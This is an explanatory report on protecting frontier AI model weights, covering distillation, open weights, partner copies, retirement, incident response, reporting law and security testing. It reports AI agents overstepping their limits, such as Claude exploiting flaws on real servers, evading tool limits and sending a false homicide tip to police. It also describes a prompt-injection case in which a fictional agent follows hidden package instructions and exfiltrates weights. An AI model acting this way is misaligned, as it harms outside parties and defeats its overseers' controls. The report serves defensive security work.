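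Companies could also share information about attacks, because an attacker may spread one campaign across several developers and cloud platforms. Anthropic already shares technical signs of attacks with other laboratories and cloud providers. The agencies want a wider exchange, but SecureWorld notes that nobody has settled who would convene it or what legal protection the companies would have. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) had already doubted in May that the US government's plans would worry Chinese laboratories. These defences can make distillation slower and more expensive, but a developer that sells model outputs to the public can't prevent it entirely.

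### Publishing the weights

A developer can close a service or repair its filters, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Baptista (2026) explains in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that it also becomes harder to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once copies have spread. Anyone with enough computing power can fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, though this may be unnecessary with some models. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies, found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

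Once a developer publishes a model's files, it no longer has a reason to guard its own copies against theft, because a thief could download the same files. The Code's exemption for models weaker than a public one rests on similar reasoning. If Hollin published a model, it could drop the two-person approval and outbound limits for those files and spend the money elsewhere.

Hollin would still have to protect the integrity of its published weights. Someone who broke into its download page could replace them with a poisoned version, so Hollin should sign the files as it would its checkpoints. Its unpublished versions, research methods and next model would need as much secrecy as before.

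### Removing a dangerous ability first

A developer can't rely on safeguards after publishing a model's weights, so it can try to leave a dangerous ability out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, promising to publish the weights by 4 November.

Moonshot noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as its later training increased. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

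Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%.

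Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills had a small effect. They lowered the share of tasks the model solved from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 solved only 33.3%, so the cuts reversed only about a sixth of the gain since then. Much of the skill probably came from general coding ability, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Someone who downloads the weights could also restore some of the lost skill by training the model on hacking material.

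Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would extend the limits of cyber ability, a narrower goal than making the model harmless. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and reported that a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. K3.1 Pro therefore gave attackers little they couldn't already get. The weakness of this rule is that the acceptable level of cyber ability rises whenever another company releases a stronger model.

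The comparison also left Moonshot with a new, uncut version to protect. This version is better at hacking than the public one, so publishing K3.1 Pro does not reduce the need to secure the uncut version.

The US agencies accuse Moonshot of using a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3. If the accusation is right, some of the ability that Anthropic protects by guarding its weights has already passed, through distillation, into weights that anyone can download.

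### Copies held by partners

Many developers rent computing power from cloud providers, and some customers want a copy of the model inside their own systems. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a licence that extends the developer's security controls to the distributor's systems, and access rules that clearly separate the two companies' roles. Hollin's licence should therefore specify who holds the encryption keys, who can start a new server, who reads the logs, and how soon the partner must report a breach.

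Each partner that hosts a copy of the model adds a chance of theft, and strong security at the Hollin data centre doesn't compensate for weak security elsewhere. If four hosts each had an independent 5% chance of having their copy stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 19%.

With a cloud provider, Hollin can keep technical control by requiring confidential computing, because its key server can refuse the key to any machine that fails attestation. But refusing the key doesn't immediately stop a machine that already has it, so the approved software should also shut down when its permission expires.

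A copy held by a government is harder for the developer to control. Suppose a defence agency wants Hollin's model on an isolated network for classified work. Machines on that network can't contact Hollin's key server, and Hollin's staff may not have clearance to read the logs or search for extra copies. The agency may protect the weights better than Hollin does, but Hollin can't check this itself. It can ask the agency to record the number and location of copies, limit who may fine-tune them, accept an inspection by someone with clearance, and confirm their deletion when the contract ends. Hollin should list whatever it can't verify as an assumption in its assurance case.

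### Changes after release

A security review covers the model and the systems that existed when the team carried it out. The UK government suggested a new risk assessment after fine-tuning, or when a model gains access to tools, and the Frontier Model Forum recommends security reviews after significant changes and at regular intervals. Hollin writes down in advance which changes count:

- A new tool, such as a web browser, gives outsiders another place to hide instructions for the model.
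- A fine-tuning service lets customers upload data that could weaken the refusals.
- Showing users the model's full reasoning makes its answers more valuable to a distiller.
- A new host adds another copy, another set of administrators and possibly another country's laws.
- A newly discovered ability can make the existing copies more attractive to steal.

Product teams may see the third change as a design decision and never mention it to the security team. Hollin therefore builds the list into its release software, which blocks any listed change until a reviewer approves it.

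### Archiving or deleting the model

When a developer withdraws a model, its weights remain as capable as before, but fewer people watch them, and staff who knew where the copies were may have left. An attacker might therefore find an old model on a neglected server easier to steal than its successor.

There are good reasons to keep one copy. Investigators may need to rerun the model after discovering an old incident, and researchers may want to compare it with later versions. Hollin should keep the archived copy listed in its register and store it encrypted on a system with no outside connection. If nobody can give a reason for keeping the copy, Hollin should delete it.

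Hollin retires a model in this order:

1. It closes customer accounts and withdraws the passwords, API keys and permissions that people and programs used to reach the model.
2. It encrypts the archive copy with a new key, which two people must act together to use.
3. It deletes every other copy in the register.
4. It destroys the old encryption keys.
5. It searches its network again and obtains written confirmation from every partner.

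Destroying a key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including backups that the team has forgotten. It doesn't affect copies that someone has already decrypted, so the second search is still necessary. The archive needs its new key before the fourth step, or Hollin will lose that copy too.

Customers who depend on a retired model will ask for more time. Hollin can extend the service for a fixed period, but must keep paying for the monitoring, updates and staff it requires. The defence agency's copy may last longest, since Hollin can't switch it off. Hollin keeps the copy's entry open in its register until the agency confirms in writing that it has deleted the weights.

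## Responding to security incidents

Some of these protections will fail, and the developer then has to limit the damage. Much as a bank would, it prepares in advance, detects the incident, judges its severity, contains it, investigates, notifies people, repairs the fault and revises its threat model. But nobody can recall or patch stolen weights the way a bank cancels a stolen card or a software company patches a faulty program. The developer may also have to retrain a model that someone has tampered with, and if one of its own agents caused the incident, that agent may still be running when the alert arrives.

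### Preparing roles, logs and authority

An ordinary response team has an incident lead, security engineers and a lawyer. A frontier developer also needs a researcher on call who can read an agent's transcript and judge what it was doing. Each role needs a deputy, because attacks often happen on weekends.

Authority to shut systems down is harder to arrange. Stopping a training run leaves thousands of expensive chips idle, and an engineer who could lose her job over a false alarm will hesitate. Hollin, the fictional developer, therefore gives the engineer on call written authority to cut off a data centre, stop a run or switch off every agent without asking anyone. It also promises not to punish anyone for a shutdown that proves unnecessary.

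The Code of Practice accepts an arrangement in which executives who run research or products also manage the response to serious incidents, while a separate executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the process. A head of research knows the systems well but has a strong interest in restarting them. At Hollin, the head of research leads the repairs, and the chief risk officer decides whether to restart the systems.

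By the time a company learns of an incident, the evidence is often scattered or overwritten, so the European Commission wants providers to start tracking beforehand, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Investigating an agent takes more than network records, so Hollin also keeps each agent's prompt, written reasoning and commands, and stores them where no agent can change them. It keeps them for years because incidents can surface late. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that a model had broken into outside systems in January. It would have missed this if it had deleted its transcripts after three months.

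### Detecting actions that look normal

Ordinary detection is designed to catch intruders, who tend to log in from unusual locations or run known malicious programs. An AI agent has valid credentials, and its harmful actions can look like the rest of its work.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It called the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour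 much less severe than the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests.

Most of the cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026). When Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

The Philadelphia case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model filled it in, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal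 data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out forms.

An Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police's unsolved murder website. The website's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most of the delay was in finding the tip, which took Anthropic more than two months according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), so the company told the police less than three weeks after finding it.

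An alarm for large transfers would have missed a few sentences typed into a public form. A monitor that compared the model's actions with its list of forbidden actions could also have missed them, since the list didn't mention forms. To catch them, the monitor would have had to assess whether someone outside the company might act on what the model had sent.

The police couldn't help, because a false tip from a model looks like any other false tip. Fortune (2026) reported that the organisations Claude broke into during the cybersecurity tests hadn't noticed the break-ins, and a developer can't count on victims having a security team as good as Hugging Face's.

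Searching old transcripts also has limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search for break-ins missed one because the AI agent doing the search overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found that set only while gathering material for METR. In the wider search that followed, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. It found nothing else as severe as the break-ins, but that result doesn't rule out less severe incidents, such as false tips.

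Anthropic has said it will keep live internet access disabled in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. That is a better test than waiting for a month with no detected incidents, which might only mean that the monitoring isn't working.

### Judging severity and containing the damage

A company usually grades an incident by how many systems or customers it affects. For stolen weights, the developer first has to find out which model they came from, whether the thief can read them, and whether the thief has enough of them to run the model. For a tampered model, it has to count the later versions built on it. For an agent, it needs to know what the agent could reach and how many other copies have the same model and permissions. The developer rarely has these answers in the first hour, so it should assume the worst case that the evidence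 allows and lower the grade later.

When an intruder is exfiltrating model weights, the developer should cut the connection first, even though this may alert the thief. Defenders sometimes leave an ordinary intruder alone for a while to watch where they go, but during weight theft every minute of waiting gives the thief more of a file that the developer can't get back.

Ending one process may not contain an agent, because the agent may have started other programs, saved passwords or left instructions for other agents, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. The team should stop every agent with the same model and similar permissions, revoke their credentials, and keep the machines intact. If the team suspects tampering, it should also withdraw the model.

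Containment can start before anyone knows how bad the incident is. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet.

### Investigating a model's actions

Investigators want to know what happened, when it began and whether it is over. When the suspect is an AI agent, they can run the same model again from the same point and count how often it does the same thing, which they can't do with a human. They need the original prompt, tools and model version to do this. They also need a closed sandbox, because the rerun could otherwise cause a second incident.

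The agent's written reasoning also helps, but it can be mistaken or misleading, so investigators should check it against network records. They shouldn't ask the suspected model to examine its own logs. If someone has tampered with the model, investigators must find the last clean checkpoint, which may require access to research compartments that the company normally keeps apart. Hollin decides beforehand who can grant that access at night.

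### What a developer must report, and when

The table lists the deadlines in Commitment 9 of the Code and in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. Reports under the Code go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. California's 15-day reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

| Rule | Type of incident | First report due |
|---|---|---|
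| Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| Code | Death of a person | 10 days |
| Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Any "critical safety incident" | 15 days |
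| SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |

The Code's reporting deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident, and California's start when the developer discovers the incident. A developer with poor monitoring therefore has longer to report after an incident than one with good monitoring. Under the Code, a developer must report once there is reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm, even without proof.

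The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. The developer may leave gaps in the report if it identifies them. While the incident is unresolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks. The final report, due within 60 days of resolution, must also analyse the root cause.

The Code defines exfiltration broadly, as access to weights or associated assets, or their transfer from secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself. An intruder who opened the files without copying them could therefore trigger the five-day deadline if the breach was "serious", a word the Code doesn't define. The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't list cybersecurity breaches, but the Code explicitly mentions weights, so the absence of harm would be a poor argument for not reporting a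 theft.

SB 53 is much narrower. It counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
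- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California law doesn't require a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights until someone is hurt as a result. By then, the developer might be unable to connect the injury to the theft. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of telling customers about a theft.

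In the Code, a near miss is a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own, but the developer may have to update its Model Report after one, and patterns of near misses belong in the report of any incident connected with them. SB 53 has no such category. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) goes further than either by counting events that could have caused harm as incidents.

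Near misses are worth recording because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. When Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models, it found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used. None had led to a compromise of outside systems, so each was a chance to repair a sandbox before that happened. The Philadelphia tip harmed nobody, and neither set of deadlines clearly covers it.

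The Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. Developers also have to notify victims, and the legal forms can distract them from doing so. Reaching victims isn't always easy. Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the organisations in its July cases when it published them.

### Repairing what can be repaired

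After someone steals a model's weights, the developer can change its keys and close the route the thief used, but the thief still has the weights. The developer can only make them less useful to the thief. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use its own copy to look for the flaws a thief would find and report them to the companies that can fix them. If the model could help someone make a weapon, the developer should tell the relevant authorities exactly what its tests showed.

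Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the developer has remedied the harm, where possible, and taken measures to assess and reduce the systemic risk. A theft can therefore count as resolved while the thief is still using the model. Hollin keeps such cases open in its own records as long as the weights are worth using.

Repairing a tampered model may mean returning to a clean checkpoint and repeating months of training. When an incident involves an agent, the developer can immediately narrow its permissions and close the gap in its environment, but changing the model's behaviour takes further training and may not work. Developers also need conditions for restarting paused work. After its incidents, Anthropic paused some training and moved teams to other work, and each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before returning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training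 after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

### A Friday night at Hollin

At 23:10 on a Friday, Hollin's security engineer receives an alert that 300 gigabytes of weights have left a rented data centre since 22:20. The data is going to an unknown address at 100 megabytes a second, over a link meant for backups.

The engineer can't tell from the amount of data how much of the model has been copied out. The full weights take up two terabytes, so 300 gigabytes could be 15% of them. It could also be 60% of a copy compressed to a quarter of that size, or more than two complete copies compressed to a sixteenth. If the files are the quarter-size version, the rest will be out by 23:43. She cuts the link at 23:14, after another 24 gigabytes have left.

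| When | What Hollin knows | Who decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 minutes | Weights are leaving for an unknown address | Security engineer, alone | Cut the link |
| First hour | A coding agent's account started the transfer; 40 other agents use the same model | Incident lead | Stop all 41 agents, withdraw their credentials, isolate the site and save its logs |
| | The public service can run from the other two sites | Incident lead | Move it there and accept slower answers |
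| First day | The files were readable and came from a 500-gigabyte compressed copy, of which 324 gigabytes left | Chief executive, advised by the incident lead and head of research | Call in the police and a forensics firm; keep the agents off |
| | Hollin has signed the Code, and nobody has been hurt | Head lawyer | Count the five days from Friday's alert; record why SB 53 requires no report yet |
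| First week | The agent followed instructions hidden in a software package's documentation | Head of research | Remove the package and repair the backup system |
| | The repairs have passed an attack by the red team | Chief risk officer | Restart the agents with narrower permissions |

On Friday night, the incident lead has three possible explanations for the transfer. An outsider may have stolen the agent's credentials, someone may have tricked the agent, or the agent may have acted on its own. Stopping the agents and revoking their credentials helps in all three cases, so she can do both before she knows which explanation is right.

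On Saturday the team learns that the thief has about 65% of the compressed copy. Nobody can run a model with a third of its layers missing, though a group with enough chips might try to train replacements. The chief executive wants to announce that the thief got "an unusable fragment". The lawyer objects that the team hasn't yet checked for earlier transfers, which could contain the rest. The team searches until Tuesday and finds no earlier transfers. Hollin sends its report to the AI Office on Wednesday afternoon, a few hours before the deadline, and lists the thief's identity as unknown.

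The threat model covered an agent that misused an engineer's permissions, but not one with its own account and a legitimate reason to handle backups. The team also finds that somebody exempted the backup link from the outbound limit during a move between data centres and never removed the exemption. Without that limit, a whole copy compressed to a sixteenth of its size could have left in 21 minutes, and the alarm took 50. Backups only go to two addresses, so Hollin now blocks every other destination on that link, which would have stopped the theft before any data left.

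### Sharing information between developers

An attacker who has fooled Hollin's agent with a poisoned package may already be trying the same package on Hollin's rivals. Those rivals could protect themselves within an hour if Hollin told them the package's name.

So far, public disclosure has the clearest record of helping. Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack prompted the audit in which Anthropic found the break-ins by its own AI. But a public account usually comes after the first investigation, and attackers can read it too.

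Information about security incidents can travel faster through private channels than through governments. The Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025 that its member firms had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Anthropic has also shared signs of distillation attacks through private channels. Among governments, California, for example, keeps incident reports out of its public records but can pass them to other authorities, and from January 2027 it will publish an anonymised summary each year.

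Lawyers have several reasons to hold information back. Competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other, and a conversation about a dangerous capability can easily turn to release dates. A frank written account of a failure may end up as evidence in a lawsuit. Transcripts can contain customers' data, and victims may not want publicity. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations in its October report and limited the detail it gave about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

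In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to ease some of these worries by protecting companies that share signs of an attack. Its protections lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025. They are also better suited to reports of malicious network addresses than to reports of a company's own model misbehaving, because the misbehavior may not be a sign of an outside attack.

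The commercial worries are just as strong. A rival that hears about a theft could use it to win over Hollin's customers, and a full explanation of the cause would reveal how Hollin stores its models and what its agents do. Much of what others need in the first hours is less sensitive. On Saturday afternoon, under an agreement its lawyers approved months earlier, Hollin sends the other developers the package's name, the hidden instructions and the address that received the data, but doesn't tell them how much of the model was taken.

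## Checking whether the security works

Hollin's written policy put an outbound limit on every link, but the thief used a link that someone had exempted. A reviewer who read only the policy would have approved the system the day before the theft. Checking security means comparing what a company has written with what its machines and staff do, and then asking whether what they do would stop the attackers named in the company's security goal.

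Appendix 4.5 of the EU's Code of Practice calls for outside security reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws). It also calls for tools that detect intrusions and a team that acts on their alerts. The Code's integrity tests similarly check staff. Many developers also rely on certificates, configuration checks and internal audits.

| Evidence | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
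|---|---|---|
| Certificate (ISO 27001, SOC 2) | The company manages security in an orderly way | Whether its controls would stop a particular attacker |
| Configuration check | Machines have the settings the company intended | Whether the settings are right, and machines missing from the list |
| Red team | These testers failed, by these routes, at that time | Better attackers, other routes and later changes |
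| Bug bounty | The company knows about the flaws that hunters reported | Flaws they missed, sold or weren't allowed to look for |
| Integrity test | Staff refused one particular offer | A patient recruiter with a better offer |
| Outside review | Independent experts found the design and evidence sound | Anything the company didn't show them |
| Internal audit | Staff follow the company's rules | Problems that managers would rather not hear about |

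### Certificates and configuration checks

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Before certifying a company, an auditor checks that it identifies its risks, chooses controls for them, makes someone responsible and corrects failures. SOC 2 comes from the American accounting profession. An accountant examines the controls a company has described and gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers their design on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

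Such documents help a bank decide whether to send Hollin its customers' data, but they are much weaker evidence that the model's weights are secure. The company chooses the scope, so a certificate can cover the public service and leave out the training cluster, and neither standard grades attackers as RAND does. In an appendix to its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had tried to "broadly align" its protection of weights with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. It also acknowledged that the protection wasn't designed to stop the most capable states. An orderly security programme can still be too weak to stop such attackers. Anyone who receives a certificate should ask for its scope and the auditor's list of exceptions.

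In a configuration check, a program reads the settings on every machine and compares them with an approved list, so any error in the list carries over into the check. The check uses few enough resources to run every hour. It would have caught the two OpenAI laptops that lacked the new package settings and flagged Hollin's backup link, unless someone had added the link's exemption to the approved list.

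Anthropic had a failure of this kind from May 2025 until April 2026. The classifiers meant to block its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon didn't run on traffic from the vendors who supply human feedback. During that time, about 50,000 people, vetted only by those vendors, had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's second risk report, explains that the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of what they flagged, so nobody reviewed the traffic.

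Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. But it had rated the risk in February without knowing about the gap, and had to correct the rating in August. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) considers this the most serious disclosure in the report. Classifiers are a safety mitigation, but a security control such as an outbound limit could also fail without anyone noticing. A log can be empty because nothing has happened or because the alarm is off, so Hollin should regularly test each control by sending something it ought to block.

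### Bug bounties and integrity tests

A bug bounty brings in people the company would not have thought to hire. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) reported that they did it as part of a bug-hunting programme. That one success is better evidence of how secure the company is than a year without reports, because it proves that a route into the company existed and that three people could find it. It doesn't by itself show how close the route came to the model weights, since bounty rules usually require hunters to stop once they have demonstrated a flaw.

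If a bug bounty programme receives few reports, that is only weak evidence of good security. Bounty hunters mostly test public-facing systems, and the rules normally forbid them from bribing employees or entering buildings. Some of the best hunters may also sell the vulnerabilities they find to buyers who pay more than the programme does.

Integrity tests have a similar problem. At Hollin, 16 people can still read or copy the full weights. Suppose someone posing as a recruiter offers each of them money for a file, and all 16 refuse and most report the offer. This is good news, especially the reports, but a real recruiter would pick one person, spend months getting to know them, and adapt the offer to their debts or beliefs. If each of the 16 independently had even a 5% chance of accepting such an offer, the chance that at least one would accept would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. Requiring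 a second person's approval protects Hollin more than knowing that everyone passed the test.

### How much a failed attack proves

A red team that gets in proves the system has a vulnerability, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence of security than companies tend to imply when they announce the result.

Suppose the attempts are independent and each has the same unknown chance of success, p. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the largest p still reasonably compatible with n straight failures is the value at which they would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives this 95% upper bound, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

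| Failed attempts, with no successes | 95% upper bound on the chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten failed attacks are too few to tell whether an attacker's chance of success per attempt is close to zero or as high as one in four. A system that attackers could beat on one attempt in four would survive all ten attempts in about one of every 18 such tests. Even a 5% chance is uncomfortable if the attacker can keep trying.

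Hollin can't afford 59 full attempts. Its security goal describes a criminal group with ten professionals and $1 million, so imitating that group faithfully could cost up to $1 million per attempt, or $59 million in all. If each attempt took three months and they ran one after another, the work would take nearly 15 years, and by the end most of the results would be about systems Hollin had long since replaced.

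The attempts also wouldn't be independent, because the same ten testers would bring the same tools and habits every time. Ten versions of one deceptive email are closer to a single test than to ten. If the testers get in and Hollin fixes the vulnerability, the count of failed attempts has to start again, because the earlier ones were made against a different system.

Automated testing may make large numbers of attempts to bypass safeguards practical. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals, that it built an automated red team and compared it with the human entrants in its bug bounties. Both tried to get past three generations of biological weapons classifiers on the same eight questions, for 24 comparisons. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

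That result concerned filters on a model's answers. Stealing weights is a different task, which may involve compromising a supplier, breaking into a locked room or threatening an employee. The formula would also greatly overstate the strength of the evidence if Hollin ran the same automated attacker 59 times, because every run would share that attacker's blind spots. Hollin would learn more from several different attackers, including some people.

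In the formula, p is the chance that *these testers* succeed, and more attempts can't remove that limit. If commercial testers fail 59 times, Hollin has learned something about criminals of similar ability, but almost nothing about an intelligence service with 100 specialists, a year to work and a software flaw that nobody else has found.

Hollin can get more from its budget by testing parts of the system. It can give the red team an ordinary employee's login and put a harmless two-terabyte file in place of the weights. It can then measure how far the testers get and how long it takes to trigger an alarm. Because the testers don't have to obtain the login themselves, each attempt takes days instead of months. Such a test can also find faults that a full attack would miss. According to the August commentary, a METR employee spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's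 system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

### An assurance case for Hollin

Testing individual parts gives Hollin separate results, and it needs an argument that connects them to its security goal. The main claim is that Hollin's protections stop the criminal group, any one employee or contractor, and Hollin's own AI agents from copying, altering or using the weights without permission. After the theft and the repairs, the security team breaks this claim into six smaller ones.

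| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hollin knows where every copy is | The register matches last week's network search | The search reaches every machine at all three sites |
| Nobody can copy the weights alone | Six months of requests, all with a second approver; testers couldn't bypass the tool | Nobody can read the weights except through the tool |
| A criminal group can't get a copy out | Testers failed ten times to remove the harmless file | The attempts were varied, and the testers were as good as the criminals |
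| An agent can't exceed its task | The red team repeated the poisoned-package attack and failed | Other hidden instructions would fail too |
| Nobody has altered the weights | The signatures match whenever a system loads the files | The weights were clean when Hollin signed them, and the key is safe |
| Staff at the two rented sites can't reach the weights | The provider's SOC 2 report | The report covers these machines and the technicians who service them |

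To find its weakest assumption, the team asks who has tried to prove each one wrong. The red team has attacked the approval tool, the outbound limits and the agents, but nobody has tested the rented sites. Hollin's only evidence for those sites is a report on controls that the provider itself described, and nobody at Hollin has checked whether the report's scope includes a technician tampering with the hardware.

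This gap is serious because the goal covers "any one employee or contractor", and RAND gave a criminal group a score of 4 out of 5 for bribery. A second claim, which looks separate in the table, depends on the same untested assumption. If a technician can get at a machine while it is running the model, they can read the weights in its memory, and the approval tool does not protect them.

Hollin could pay for a test at a rented site, with the provider's consent. Until then it could run the model only at its own data centre, which would reduce its capacity. Confidential computing would help less, because a technician could attach a device to the memory. The cheapest option is to remove the provider's staff from the attackers covered by the security goal. That would be honest, but it would not reduce the risk.

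Checking the table row by row would miss another fault. The goal is to stop people from copying, altering *or using* the weights without permission, but none of the six claims deals with use. Any of the 100 employees who can query the unreleased model could let a friend use their account. Hollin logs their queries, but it has never tested whether anyone would notice this kind of sharing. It has to either add a seventh claim about use, with its own evidence, or remove "using" from the goal.

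### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes this information to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters couldn't independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

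Anthropic disputed this description of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to any precise rating, because reviewers without access can't see the controls a company keeps secret or check whether the controls it discloses work. Their rating could therefore be too low or too high.

Anthropic agrees with its critics on the larger point. In its August risk report, it says its ASL-3 protection is aimed at cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The protection isn't meant to cover sophisticated insiders, or nation-state attackers who use novel chains of zero-day flaws. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop these attackers. It hasn't inspected its rivals' systems, so its claim about them carries less authority than its claim about its own.

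Anthropic's February report drew the boundary in more detail. It excluded:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, for example through new attack chains or a compromised insider;
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can develop new attacks using zero-days;
- sophisticated insiders, and insiders with persistent access to systems that process the weights.

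The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because Anthropic classifies insiders by their access, not their skill, as it did in its ASL-3 standard of May 2025. An unskilled engineer with the right login therefore counts as sophisticated. The definition also leaves some doubt about who is an insider. Anthropic offers its models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and an administrator at one of those companies might have the required access without being an Anthropic employee.

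SL3 covers insiders with significant access, so Anthropic's stated aim falls short of SL3 on this point, regardless of what the company's controls achieve in practice. This gap is evident from the public documents and is consistent with a rating of "at or just below" SL3.

The February report also lists ten controls. Some are familiar, such as outbound limits and approval by a second person. Others are more specific: staff devices run only company-approved software, people with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject valid credentials used from outside approved network locations. The list is sensible, and an outside tester could check several items in an afternoon, for instance by trying a copied credential from a hotel. Without such tests, readers have only Anthropic's description. In the August version, the company blacked out caveats on six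 of the ten controls without saying which six.

Anthropic's August report suggests the work will get harder because new data centres come from providers whose security varies, and models are improving faster than defences. The company also says that its own identity checks and defences against distillation make stealing the weights relatively more attractive, because they close other routes to a model's abilities. Evidence that a system could withstand last year's attackers will therefore become less useful even if nobody changes the system.

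Anthropic's roadmap aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. This is a strange target, because the company observes in the same paragraph that security depends on the weakest link, and an attacker needs to exploit only one of the unfinished items. Elsewhere in the roadmap, the company says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

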